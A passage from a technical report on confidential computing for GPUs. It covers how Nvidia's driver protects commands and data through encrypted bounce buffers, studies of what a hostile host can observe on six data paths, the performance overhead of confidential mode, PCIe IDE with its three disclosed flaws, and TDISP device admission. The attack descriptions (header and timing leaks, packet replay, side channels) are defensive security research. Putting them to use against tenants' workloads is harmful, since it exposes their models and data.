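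*机密计算* (2024), a blog post on Nvidia's driver code, reproduces comments that describe how the driver handles this. One function moves a channel to a new range of IVs on both the CPU and the GPU. The driver may call it only when the channel is idle and the receiver has decrypted everything already sent, because older messages would no longer match. If a counter is about to overflow, the encryption functions return an error instead of restarting from zero. The driver can also reserve an IV in advance, with a "freshness bit" to prevent accidental reuse. One comment mentions a 64-bit encryption counter, so Nvidia may have divided the IV differently from the example in its patent application.

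Nvidia confirms in its general-release notes for Hopper that IVs are deterministic and do not repeat. It also limits a confidential GPU to 18 CUDA contexts at a time (a program normally uses one context per GPU), because the system has a limited number of secure copy-engine channels.

### Launching a kernel

Commands need protection too, because a host that could edit them might make the GPU skip part of a calculation or use the wrong data, even if the host never read the model's weights.

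On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes commands to a buffer in system memory and adds the buffer's address to a circular queue. It advances a "put" pointer that marks the end of the queue, then writes to a "doorbell" register to alert the GPU. The GPU fetches and runs the commands. The last one updates a semaphore, a value in memory that the driver keeps checking to find out when the work is done.

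In confidential mode, the GPU cannot read a command queue in private memory, and the CPU cannot write one into the protected region. A copy engine could bring encrypted commands into the region, but the command that starts the copy would also need protection. SEC2 avoids this problem by taking commands directly from shared memory. The driver signs them with an HMAC, a code that only someone with the signing key can compute, and SEC2 checks the code before running them.

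Gu and colleagues traced the process in the driver for unified virtual memory (UVM), which moves pages between system and GPU memory as programs need them. At startup, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2 that create 16 launch channels, whose queues are inside the protected region. Each launch channel alternates between two sets of commands, one fixed and one that changes with every job.

To start a job, the driver encrypts the job's commands and a new changeable set and places both in shared memory. The fixed set decrypts the changeable set into the protected region. The changeable set then decrypts the job's commands and starts them on another copy engine. A partner channel advances the launch channel's put pointer so the next cycle begins with the fixed set again. The copy engines encrypt the semaphores before sending them back, so the host cannot fake a job's completion.

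To run a CUDA kernel that multiplies a prompt by a matrix of weights, the GPU needs the kernel's code, the addresses of the prompt, weights and output, and a launch configuration that specifies how many threads to run. On an ordinary GPU, the CPU sends the addresses and configuration in plaintext. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI*, Nvidia states that the driver encrypts and signs all command buffers and kernels before they cross the bus.

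The exact route is uncertain because the user-mode driver is closed-source. Gu and colleagues expect the code to travel through a copy engine, as the weights do. They suggest that SEC2 or a similar engine fetches the encrypted addresses and configuration, then verifies and decrypts them inside the protected region just before the kernel runs. The launch may go through SEC2 or channels like those in the UVM driver.

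Asad and Grunseid instead conclude, from timing measurements and system call traces on a B200, that every kernel launch passes through an encrypted request to the GSP. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel-mode driver, which does not see kernel launches. The two groups tested different GPU generations and driver versions, which could explain the disagreement.

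### Six data paths under test

Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data travels between a confidential VM and an H100, and checked what a hostile host could learn or change on each. They ran driver versions 550 and 570 on a server with AMD SEV-SNP and assigned one GPU to the VM. They modified the drivers to log each transfer and the keys it used.

| Data path | Information the host can observe | Possible manipulation |
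|---|---|---|
| Requests to the GSP | Memory addresses, queue positions and message headers | Reordering, repeating or skipping requests |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Whether a transfer is large or small, from its timing | None reported |
| Memory faults | A pointer that advances with each fault | None reported |
| Unified virtual memory | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals | Pointing SEC2 to other commands, though it should reject any with a bad signature |
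| Memory wiping | The wipe commands and completion signals | Faking a completion signal |
| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown |

The clearest leak was in the remote procedure calls the kernel-mode driver uses to send management requests to the GSP. Gu and colleagues logged every request and matched the codes against 1,588 command types from Nvidia's development kit. They then dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor, as an attacker would, and found that the contents of requests and replies were encrypted but their headers were not.

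An attacker first has to find these queues in the VM's memory. A table of 129 addresses points to them, and its first entry is the table's own address. The hypervisor can therefore find the table by searching for a 4,096-byte page that begins with its own address. From the table, it can find each queue's read and write positions and track requests as they enter and leave. Each header also gives the number of queue elements that a request occupies. Gu and colleagues say an attacker can infer the type of request with high accuracy if it occupies more than one element.

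The host can also write to these headers, and by changing the read and write positions it might make the GSP process requests out of order, repeat them or miss some. Gu and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not report carrying out an attack. If the GSP keeps message counters as the copy engines do, it should reject repeated and reordered requests, and the host could do little more than make the GPU stop working.

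The kernel-mode driver uses the second path to read or write small pieces of memory in the protected region. Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 such transfers over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about as long as the request itself, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer. A host that times the requests could therefore tell large transfers from small ones. The researchers did not show that this reveals anything about a model or its prompts. They recommend that Nvidia make all requests take the same time or add random delays.

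For the third path, they wrote a CUDA program that deliberately caused memory faults. The GSP encrypted each fault report before placing it in shared memory. The host could see only the pointer in BAR0 that advances with each report.

On the next two paths, the leaks come from SEC2. Because it cannot encrypt, none of the 44 keys protects its messages to the CPU, and its completion signals cross the bus in plaintext. In the UVM driver, the signed startup commands are also readable, but they contain no secrets. An attacker who altered SEC2's queue could direct it to their own commands, but those would lack a valid signature.

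Memory wiping has fewer safeguards, because the driver relies on an unprotected signal from SEC2 that a wipe is complete. A false signal could cause the driver to reuse memory that still held old data. The firewalls would still block the host, so the data would be exposed mainly to other programs in the same VM. Gu and colleagues found that newer drivers derive a separate encryption key for wipe commands but do not yet use it. They asked Nvidia why SEC2 cannot encrypt.

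The CUDA path carries the company's weights and prompts, and outsiders can check it less than any other path. Gu and colleagues wrote a test program that called the user-mode driver directly, and replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with a version that logged every call. They found that the driver obtains user-mode keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and encrypts data with OpenSSL. They could not tell from this whether the driver encrypts everything it should, or what it leaves in plaintext around the encrypted data. When a user on Nvidia's developer forum asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was that these are internal names that Nvidia does not document further.

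Gu and colleagues did not recover the contents of any encrypted message on the five paths they could examine, but they showed that the host can observe some of the activity around those messages. Nvidia had written in its post on the H100 that encrypting command buffers, synchronization signals and other driver data prevents side-channel attacks on user data. But SEC2's signals were in plaintext, so this encryption was incomplete in the drivers tested. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team, but mention no reply or fix.

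## What the bounce buffer costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran 0.2 percent slower with protection on. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog found that protected kernels on an H100 took 0.48 percent longer on average if the program had copied their data to the GPU beforehand. Compared with unprotected kernels whose data was copied beforehand, kernels that fetched pages from system memory as needed took about 5 times as long with protection off and 189 times as long with it on, because each page then had to go through the bounce buffer.

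Asad and Grunseid broke this communication overhead down on a B200. They work at Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing that the overhead is low. They ran each test twice on a single server with two Intel processors and eight B200s, using the same disks, model files and GPUs. One run used a TDX confidential VM with the GPU in confidential mode, and the other used an ordinary VM with the mode off, so the difference includes the overhead of both TDX and the GPU's protections. They also rebooted between runs, because earlier programs could leave the GPU in a state that slowed it down. In an early run without these controls, the loss appeared to be 16 percent on a workload that really lost 2 percent.

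### Loading the weights

Large copies between the VM and the B200 ran at about 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, and encryption kept one CPU core about 77 percent busy. More threads did not help, and with 16 the rate to the GPU fell to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid conclude that only about one core's worth of encryption runs at a time for each GPU.

At 10 gigabytes per second, 140 gigabytes of weights take 14 seconds to load. Yin and Wang measured 55 gigabytes per second on an unprotected B300, which would load them in 2.5 seconds. They also found that the one-core limit applies to each CUDA context rather than to the whole GPU. Several processes copying at once, each with its own context, reached 34 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, enough to load the same weights in about 4 seconds.

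Other measurements are lower. Asad and Grunseid give 3.5 gigabytes per second in another part of their paper without explaining the difference, and loading would take 40 seconds at that rate. Yang and colleagues reached only 3.03 gigabytes per second with an H100 on a server where one core could encrypt at most 3.36. The GPU generation probably doesn't explain the lower speed, since Yin and Wang got 10 gigabytes per second from an H200, which has the same Hopper architecture.

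Loading a model can take far longer than these rates suggest if the software is inefficient. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 63-gigabyte model into a confidential B300 with the default loader of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Transferring that much data at 11 gigabytes per second, the rate they measured for one context, would take less than 6 seconds. A loader that spread the work over eight contexts created in advance cut the loading time to 8.4 seconds with protection still on.

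### Launching kernels

Once the weights are in GPU memory, little data crosses the bus, but the CPU must still send a command to launch each kernel. Asad and Grunseid timed a single launch at 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, about 4.5 times as long. Waiting for the GPU to finish, without launching anything, took about 1.6 microseconds in both cases. The extra 12 microseconds per launch add up because a language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can require hundreds of launches.

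To measure the combined effect, they wrote a program that imitates one decoding step, in which a model produces the next token for each of eight requests. The program runs 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, then an output layer, for a total of about 181 launches, and copies the result to the CPU. They also recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can start with one command.

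| How the CPU starts the step | Protection off | Protection on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| As one CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

The GPU does the same calculations in both cases, so nearly all of the loss comes from how the CPU submits them. But the cost of a single launch explains only part of it:

181 launches × 12.25 µs ≈ 2,200 µs, or 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds

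Asad and Grunseid do not account for the other 1.5 milliseconds. They call 12 microseconds per launch a floor and report about 31 microseconds when one confidential VM has all eight GPUs, but the imitation step ran on a single GPU. Copying the result to the CPU is also too quick to explain the remaining time, since the same kind of copy took 5.3 microseconds in a shorter test. The full gap averages about 20 microseconds for each of the 181 launches. Launching a real matrix multiplication may take longer than the launch they timed on its own.

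In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found a similar increase on a B300, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds per launch. They work at Tinfoil, a company that runs models in confidential VMs. Running vLLM without CUDA graphs increased its slowdown from confidential mode by 25 to 35 percentage points.

vLLM splits the graph for each step at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones). Asad and Grunseid estimate that this leaves about 185 launches per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model, confidential mode lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and they attribute the entire 2.28 milliseconds to those launches. That explanation is not fully convincing, because their imitation step slowed by 3.7 milliseconds over almost the same number of launches, and later in the paper they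 blame the same vLLM slowdown on a copy that stalls at the end of each step.

### The copy that stalls each step

After each step, the CPU needs a copy of the tokens the model generated. On an ordinary GPU, the serving software requests this tiny copy and prepares the next step without waiting for it. In confidential mode, the request blocks the CPU thread until the data has come through the bounce buffer. The GPU sits idle until that thread sends it more work.

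Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with SGLang, another program for serving language models, and an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200. With 64 simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced output from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and the GPU was busy 57 percent of the time instead of 74. The loss was about 35 to 39 percent across the loads they tested. They then ran a model whose design already prevents SGLang from preparing the next step early. This model had no overlap to lose, and confidential mode slowed it by only 1.7 to 2.8 percent.

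The remedy is to let a separate thread wait for the copy. With this change and other patches from Nvidia, the loss on a single B200 was under 1 percent at every load tested, although one test combining long prompts and long answers still lost 6.5 percent. These runs used a 72-billion-parameter model, and a fixed delay would be a smaller share of its longer steps even without the patches. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the patches cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection, so the model's size does not explain the whole improvement.

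Yin and Wang got a similar result on a B300 by turning off the overlap in vLLM, which raised throughput in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Without confidential mode, the same server produced 4,522 with the overlap and 4,153 without it, so with the overlap off, confidential mode reduced throughput by only about 1 percent. When the server had to load 1.1 gibibytes of saved conversation data back into GPU memory, turning off the overlap also cut the delay before the first token from 935 to 413 milliseconds. The delay without confidential mode was 405 milliseconds.

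One study found that running kernels one at a time slowed its protected and unprotected servers equally, so it ruled out launch overhead as a cause of the slowdown. A profile of vLLM instead attributed almost all the lost time to 1,138 small copies to the GPU, each of which took 44 times as long as normal. But reusing memory for those copies instead of allocating it each time did not help, so the profile may show where vLLM was waiting rather than what delayed it. Asad and Grunseid, and Verma and Drean, however, both found a large penalty for launching kernels one at a time, so how much launches and copies each contribute probably depends on the model and the software version.

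### Traffic between GPUs

A model spread over several GPUs also loses speed on NVLink, which Blackwell GPUs encrypt. Among four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found 11 to 18 percent less bandwidth for direct copies, and small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. But on a well-configured server, a 229-billion-parameter model lost only about 3 percent of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four.

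Those figures are for answers of 2,048 tokens. With 256-token answers, the eight-GPU loss rose to 14 percent. The GPUs exchange large amounts of data while they process the prompt, and the slowdown from that exchange is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

Training requires heavy communication throughout. Asad and Grunseid put the slowdown at 10 to 13 percent on eight GPUs and attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. This range excludes a run with 8-bit numbers, in which each training step took 24 percent longer.

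Encryption is unlikely to explain all of the slowdown. Verma and Drean found that training lost 18 to 32 percent of its speed in confidential mode, and the largest loss was on H200s, which do not encrypt NVLink traffic. Each small exchange between GPUs took 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. Verma and Drean suspect that the GPU's firmware adds a fixed delay to every such operation in confidential mode, but they could not check because the firmware is closed.

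### Why the published figures differ

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (July 2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith reported much higher overhead than the 1 to 3 percent that Asad and Grunseid give for well-configured inference. They rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and sent it requests at a fixed rate. Confidential mode increased latency by about 21 to 30 percent, depending on the model and the measure.

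Much of this increase was probably time spent in a queue. Requests for the smaller model, Mistral-7B, arrived ten times a second, and the first token took an average of 280 seconds even without protection. In another test in the same paper, the server's throughput leveled off at about 1.54 requests per second without protection and 1.32 with it. If both tests used similar requests, the fixed-rate test overloaded the server. Each request then waited longer than the one before it, by the time needed to serve one request minus the time between arrivals:

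Protection off: 1/1.54 − 1/10 ≈ 0.55 seconds

Protection on: 1/1.32 − 1/10 ≈ 0.66 seconds

The wait grows 20 percent faster in confidential mode, close to the 21.8 percent increase measured in the time to the first token. The server's capacity fell by only 14 percent, or 17 percent for the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Wang and colleagues report throughput drops of 17.7 and 21.1 percent in the fixed-rate test, but they divide the loss by the confidential throughput. Divided by normal throughput, the drops are 15.0 and 17.5 percent.

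That is still well above 3 percent, and the H100 itself does not seem to be the reason, since Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of only 4 to 8 percent on an H100 with an AMD host. Wang and colleagues did not name or profile their serving software, so the cause remains unknown. Their results would be consistent with a server that lacked the patches for confidential mode. Nvidia used a patched version of SGLang in its own B300 benchmark and reported losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent.

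| Workload | Study | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, unpatched SGLang | Asad and Grunseid | 35–39% of throughput |
| One B200, patched SGLang | Asad and Grunseid | Usually under 1% of throughput |
| Four or eight B200s, patched, long answers | Asad and Grunseid | 1.5–3% of throughput |
| B300s, patched SGLang | Nvidia | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |
| One H100, AMD host | Chrapek and colleagues | 4–8% of throughput |
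| One H100, Intel host, fixed request rate | Wang and colleagues | 15–17.5% of throughput, 21–30% higher latency |
| Training on eight B200s | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |
| Training on eight H200s or B300s | Verma and Drean | 18–32% of throughput |

### What direct access would change

If the GPU could read and write the VM's private memory directly, with hardware encrypting traffic on the bus, data would no longer have to pass through the bounce buffer. AMD's version removes the extra copies and the software encryption. Loading 140 gigabytes could then take closer to 2.5 seconds than 14. The copy at the end of each step could run in the background again without patches to the serving software.

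The effect of direct access on kernel launches is harder to predict. Yang and colleagues traced a launch on an H100 and found that the driver allocated a bounce buffer and converted private pages to shared ones, which required slow calls out of the confidential VM. Direct access should make those calls unnecessary, but any time the GPU's firmware spends on its own checks could remain. None of these studies measured the time for the calls and the time for the checks separately.

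Direct access would not reduce the overhead of traffic between GPUs, so most of the speed loss in eight-GPU training would remain. A single GPU with patched software loses under 1 percent of its speed in most inference tests, so it has little to gain. Workloads that keep moving data in and out of the GPU, including those spread over several servers, would benefit more. Asad and Grunseid expect that network cards could again exchange data directly with GPU memory if both devices supported the scheme. Their B200 server did not yet support it, and according to *CVM-Store* (2026), a paper on storage for confidential VMs, the necessary hardware was still not widely available in October 2026.

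## Encrypting the PCIe link with IDE

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) is the part of the PCIe standard that would let hardware, instead of Nvidia's driver, encrypt traffic between the CPU and the GPU. PCI-SIG, the industry consortium that maintains PCIe, first published IDE as an amendment to version 5.0 and later included it in version 6.0.

### What a PCIe packet contains

PCIe devices communicate in transaction layer packets. Each packet has a header that gives its type, its length, and either its destination address or the device it should return to. Many packets also carry a data payload.

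A write contains its data and needs no reply. A read contains only an address, and the recipient returns the data in a separate packet called a completion. When a GPU fetches a block of weights by DMA, it sends reads to the root complex and gets completions back. Many reads can be waiting at once, so the GPU labels each read, and the completion repeats that label to show which read it answers.

IDE encrypts the payload with AES-GCM, the cipher Nvidia's driver uses for bounce buffers. The authentication tag covers the whole packet, including the header, so an attacker cannot redirect a write by changing its address. According to Cadence, which sells tools for testing PCIe designs, one tag can cover several packets to save bandwidth. IDE also adds an unencrypted prefix to each packet. Cadence explains that the prefix identifies the stream (the encrypted connection the packet belongs to) and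 the set of keys in use, so the receiver can decrypt the packet.

As with bounce buffers, counters at both ends make a replayed packet fail its tag check. IDE keeps separate counts for writes, reads and completions because PCIe lets some kinds of packet overtake others. Intel (2023) explains in a guide for device makers that a failed check or overflowing counter puts the stream into an "insecure" state. Someone who tampers with packets can therefore break the connection but should not be able to make either end accept altered data.

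The header remains in plaintext because switches need it to route the packet. PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the header in memory requests, but both ends must support it.

### Link IDE and selective IDE

Link IDE protects traffic between two directly connected ports. A switch between the GPU and the CPU decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next hop, so it handles plaintext and becomes part of the TCB.

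Selective IDE protects traffic between the GPU and the root port, which is the CPU's end of the connection. Switches between them forward packets without being able to decrypt them. Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* describes IDE as a defense against attackers with bus analyzers, interposer cards or compromised switches. Link IDE does not protect against a compromised switch, so Intel's (2025) specification for TDX Connect, which extends TDX to devices, uses only selective streams.

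A port can use both forms at once. For each packet, the sender looks for a selective stream that matches the packet's address and destination, then for a default selective stream, then for a link stream. If it finds none, it sends the packet unencrypted, so a server with IDE switched on can still send some traffic in plaintext.

### How both ends get their keys

A hypervisor that installed the keys could also decrypt the traffic. TDISP, the companion standard for admitting devices to confidential VMs, instead assigns key installation to a TEE security manager (TSM), a trusted component on the host. On Intel's processors, the TDX module is the main part of the TSM.

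The module opens an SPDM session with the device. The hypervisor carries the messages to and from a mailbox on the device but cannot read the encrypted ones. The module then generates random 256-bit keys, writes them into the root port, and sends copies to the device through the session. Once the device confirms the keys, the module signals it to start using them.

Each stream needs six keys, because writes, reads and completions each have one key per direction. Both ends can also store a second set, so the module can load new keys while the old ones are still in use and then switch over. One bit in each packet's prefix shows which set the sender used.

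The root port's settings need the same protection as the keys. Once the hypervisor enables TDX Connect, only the TDX module can change the settings that affect IDE. *ACAI* (2023), a research design that connects accelerators to Arm's confidential VMs, likewise lets only its trusted monitor access the root port's configuration. The design also relies on IDE to stop one device from forging another's identity in a packet header.

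### The bit that marks trusted traffic

One device can serve confidential and ordinary VMs over the same encrypted stream, so encryption alone does not show where a packet came from. The prefix therefore includes a T bit, which marks a packet as coming from a trusted execution environment. The authentication tag covers this bit too, so nobody on the bus can change it undetected.

In TDX Connect, the root port decrypts and checks each DMA request, then passes it to the IOMMU with its T bit. If the bit is clear, the IOMMU uses the hypervisor's address tables, and the request cannot reach private memory. If the bit is set, the IOMMU uses a second set of tables that only the TDX module can change. These tables can give a device access to a VM's private pages.

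The T bit describes the sender, but no bit describes the target, so a GPU that reads the VM's memory cannot determine from the packets whether the data came from a private or a shared page. Intel advises device makers not to keep both kinds of data in the same cache unless the cache records which data is private and which is shared.

### An encrypted link to a malicious device

IDE protects data only between the two ports, so it can't protect data from an operator who controls one of them. Suppose the operator of the medical-records company's server builds a card that follows the IDE standard and installs it in place of the GPU. The card completes the SPDM exchange, receives its keys, and encrypts every packet, so a bus analyzer captures only ciphertext and headers. But if the VM sends patient records to the card, the card decrypts them and sends them to the operator, even though IDE has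 worked correctly.

IDE does not establish whether a device is trustworthy, so the VM has to check the certificate and firmware measurements that the card supplied over SPDM and reject a card it does not recognize. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of research designs, notes that most of them authenticate and encrypt transfers, but some lack a hardware root of trust, the protected store of keys and code that a chip needs to reliably prove its identity.

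Who performs the check also matters. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) describes boot firmware that authenticates PCIe and USB devices over SPDM and connects only approved ones. In emulation, adding this authentication increased the instructions executed while the firmware was running by 13 percent and the processor cycles used by 8 percent. It helps a server's owner keep out a planted device, but not a tenant who distrusts the owner, because the owner controls the boot firmware.

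IDE does not determine which VM may use a device. In TDX Connect, a device that serves several VMs normally uses one IDE stream, with the same keys, for all of them, so the device and the TDX module have to keep the VMs' data apart by other means.

IDE also does not limit what memory a device can reach. The malicious card can set the T bit on every packet it sends, and the authentication tags will be valid because the card computed them itself. The card still cannot read the VM's private memory, because the trusted address tables give it no access until the VM accepts it. TDISP governs that acceptance. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), a set of Linux patches for TDX Connect, accordingly describes link encryption as a prerequisite for assigning trusted devices to VMs.

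### IDE compared with the encrypted bounce buffer

Both methods keep transferred data secret on the bus, but they encrypt it at different points and give the keys to different components.

| | Encrypted bounce buffer | Selective IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption on the host | Nvidia's driver, in software inside the VM | Root port, in hardware |
| Encryption on the GPU | Mainly the copy engines | The GPU's PCIe port |
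| Location of the keys | The VM's private memory and the GPU | The root port and the GPU's port |
| Where the GPU fetches data | Shared memory, which holds ciphertext | The VM's private memory |
| Where plaintext appears | Inside the CPU while the driver encrypts or decrypts, and inside the GPU | Inside the CPU between the memory controller and the root port, and inside the GPU |
| What the hypervisor can see | Ciphertext, some message headers and queue positions | No shared copy of the data |
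| What someone on the bus can see | Ciphertext, packet headers and timing | Ciphertext, packet headers (partly hidden if both ends support it) and timing |

Access control inside the CPU matters more with IDE than with bounce buffers. Only the VM and the GPU have the keys to data in a bounce buffer, so a mistake in the IOMMU's tables exposes only ciphertext. With IDE, the memory controller decrypts data before the root port encrypts it for the device. If the trusted tables wrongly let another device read one of the VM's pages, that device would receive usable data.

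IDE could also reveal more than bounce buffers do to someone watching the bus. With bounce buffers, all transfers go through the same areas of shared memory, so the addresses in packet headers reveal little about the data. A GPU with direct access puts the addresses of the VM's own pages in its requests. Unless both ends encrypt that part of the header, an observer could see which pages the GPU uses and how often.

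Neither method hides the delays that heavy traffic causes for other devices, and encrypting the packets does not remove them. *USBSnoop* (2025) summarizes an earlier attack, Invisible Probe, which used a network card that shared PCIe lanes with a GPU. The attacker could infer the architecture of a machine-learning model on the GPU from delays in the card's own traffic alone. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a similar attack in which one GPU repeatedly times its own reads of the server's memory. These reads slow down while another GPU generates text, and the attacker can infer from the length of the slowdown how long the answer was or whether the model refused to answer.

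### Three flaws in the standard

In December 2025, CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University center that coordinates security disclosures, published *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification*, which describes three flaws that four Intel employees found in the IDE standard. Each flaw may let a receiver accept a packet that arrives at the wrong time, even though IDE is supposed to protect against stale data.

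CVE-2025-9612 concerns packet order. According to AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025), the standard gave too little guidance on ordering and on keeping labels unique, so an attacker may be able to replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection. The receiver could then process stale data, for example if a GPU reads a buffer before the write meant to update it. The separate packet counts may be part of the reason, since a count for one kind of packet does not by itself show whether another kind has overtaken it.

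CVE-2025-9613 concerns reads that time out. After a timeout, the requester can reuse the read's label for a new read. If the old read's completion then arrives, its label matches the new read, and the requester may accept the wrong data. AMD warns that the data could also end up in the wrong security context, which would break confidentiality as well as integrity.

CVE-2025-9614 affects devices that move from one trusted context to another, for example when an operator reassigns a device to a different VM. The standard did not give enough guidance on changing the keys and clearing packets from the old context, so a delayed write from the first VM could take effect after the device had moved to the second. The Hacker News quoted PCI-SIG as warning that all three flaws could let an adversary breach the isolation between trusted execution environments.

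An attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe interface, according to CERT/CC. Intel's security advisory (2025) describes the attacker as privileged software on the host and the attacks as highly complex. It gives each flaw low scores on CVSS, the standard severity scale: 1.8 out of 10 on version 4.0 and 3.0 on version 3.1. AMD also lists 1.8. Spain's national cybersecurity institute lists medium scores for two of the flaws on version 3: 5.1 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) and 6.5 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9613* (2025).

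The scores are low partly because of the access an attacker needs. But the operator of a rented server already has this access, and IDE is meant to protect tenants from such an attacker. The scores therefore understate how much the flaws matter for confidential computing, although the attacks' complexity still reduces the risk.

PCI-SIG responded with a correction to PCIe 6.0, called Erratum #1, and a draft change to the standard, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement". It plans to include the change in versions 6.5 and 7.1, and manufacturers can also apply it to 5.x systems. CERT/CC expects firmware and hardware updates to provide fixes. It warns that operating systems and applications may not notice an attack, because IDE works below them.

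Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores as affected, along with the Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B series for network equipment. AMD says its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors may be affected. For the delayed-write flaw, Intel recommends updating to the first production release of TDX Connect, which was not yet out when Intel disclosed the flaws and was expected in version 2.1 of the TDX module.

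CERT/CC lists Nvidia as not affected, without giving a reason. A GPU that uses encrypted bounce buffers does not rely on IDE to protect its data, so its own counters would still detect stale blocks on an affected processor.

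## Admitting a GPU to a confidential virtual machine with TDISP

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is the part of the PCIe standard that lets a confidential VM admit a device to its private memory. PCI-SIG published it in 2022, and AMD and Intel helped write it. An admitted GPU could read model weights from private memory and write answers back without a bounce buffer.

The hypervisor has to configure the GPU, choose the addresses of its BAR windows and assign it to a VM. A hostile hypervisor could therefore present a fake GPU, change a real one's settings after the VM has inspected them, or reroute the VM's commands to another device. TDISP leaves this setup to the hypervisor, but the GPU must then freeze its settings and the VM must inspect them before the GPU can access private memory. If someone later changes a frozen setting, the GPU stops working for the VM.

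### The two security managers

A trusted component at each end of the bus runs the protocol. On the host, this is the TSM, which also installs the IDE keys. In the GPU, it is the device security manager, which locks the card's settings, reports them and tracks the card's state. The standard defines the device security manager by its duties, so a manufacturer can decide where to put it. In an Nvidia GPU, it would probably be firmware on one of the security processors.

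The two managers communicate through the same SPDM session that carries the IDE keys. The hypervisor relays the encrypted messages, so it can delay or drop them but cannot read or forge them.

A VM uses TDISP to admit individual device interfaces, and one card can have several. For example, a network card may present itself as many virtual cards so that the operator can give one to each VM. Each interface has its own state, but they all share the card's SPDM session. A VM that gets a whole GPU, as in Nvidia's confidential mode, has only one interface to admit.

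### From setup to direct access

An interface is always in one of four states.

| State | How the GPU gets there | What the GPU can do |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | It starts here and returns when the TSM detaches it from a VM | Work as an ordinary device, using shared memory |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The TSM sends a lock request | Report its identity and settings |
| RUN | The TSM sends a start request after the VM accepts the GPU | Read and write the VM's private memory |
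| ERROR | The GPU detects a threat to the VM's data | Nothing that involves the VM's data |

In CONFIG_UNLOCKED, the hypervisor can change any setting, so the VM must not send secrets to the GPU. The GPU also rejects packets whose T bit marks them as coming from a confidential VM. In the sequence Intel describes, the hypervisor first gives the GPU to the VM as an ordinary device, because it may have no information about whether the VM's software supports TDISP. The VM then detects that the GPU supports TDISP and requests that the hypervisor attach it as a trusted device.

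The hypervisor then asks the TSM to lock the interface. When the lock request arrives, the device security manager checks that the configuration meets TDISP's security requirements and freezes every setting that could affect the VM's data, including the BARs. Each of these settings either becomes read-only or sends the interface to ERROR if changed (AMD, 2023). According to AMD, a locked GPU cannot perform DMA at all. A proposed Linux patch, *Add Device Security (TVM Guest) operations support*, describes a narrower rule, under which the GPU cannot send or accept packets with the T bit set.

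The VM now inspects the GPU's certificates and signed measurements to identify the card and its firmware. It also reads an interface report that describes how the hypervisor has configured the card. The report lists the ranges of registers and device memory that the VM can access, along with their security attributes, and may include device-specific details.

The VM compares these ranges with the addresses the hypervisor gave it. According to AMD, this can reveal whether the hypervisor has tampered with the mapping by putting the ranges in the wrong order, leaving gaps between them, or mapping them to a different device. The VM has to check every page, because the hypervisor could misplace any one of them. A 16-megabyte register window, the size of the H100's BAR0, spans 4,096 pages.

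The report reaches the VM through the hypervisor, which could try to alter it. Intel's TDX module therefore keeps two 48-byte SHA-384 digests, one of the report and one of the certificates and measurements. The VM hashes the copies it receives, and the module compares the results with its own digests. On AMD's processors, the VM requests the same documents from the secure processor over an encrypted channel.

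If the VM accepts the GPU, it has to approve two sets of mappings. One lets the VM's software reach the GPU's registers, and the other lets the GPU reach private memory. On Intel's processors, the hypervisor prepares both in advance, but they stay "pending", with no effect, until the VM accepts them. The VM then tells the TDX module that it is ready and asks the hypervisor to have the module issue the start request. The device security manager moves the interface to RUN, where the settings remain frozen. The medical-records company's driver could now give the GPU the private address of the weights, and the GPU would fetch them directly.

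### Errors and detachment

TDISP defines some of the conditions that send an interface to ERROR, such as reprogramming the BARs, and manufacturers can add their own. Host software can also trigger ERROR by performing operations in the wrong order. In a proposed patch to the Linux code for assigning devices to VMs, Xu warns that the device will go to ERROR if the host disables it before detaching it from the VM.

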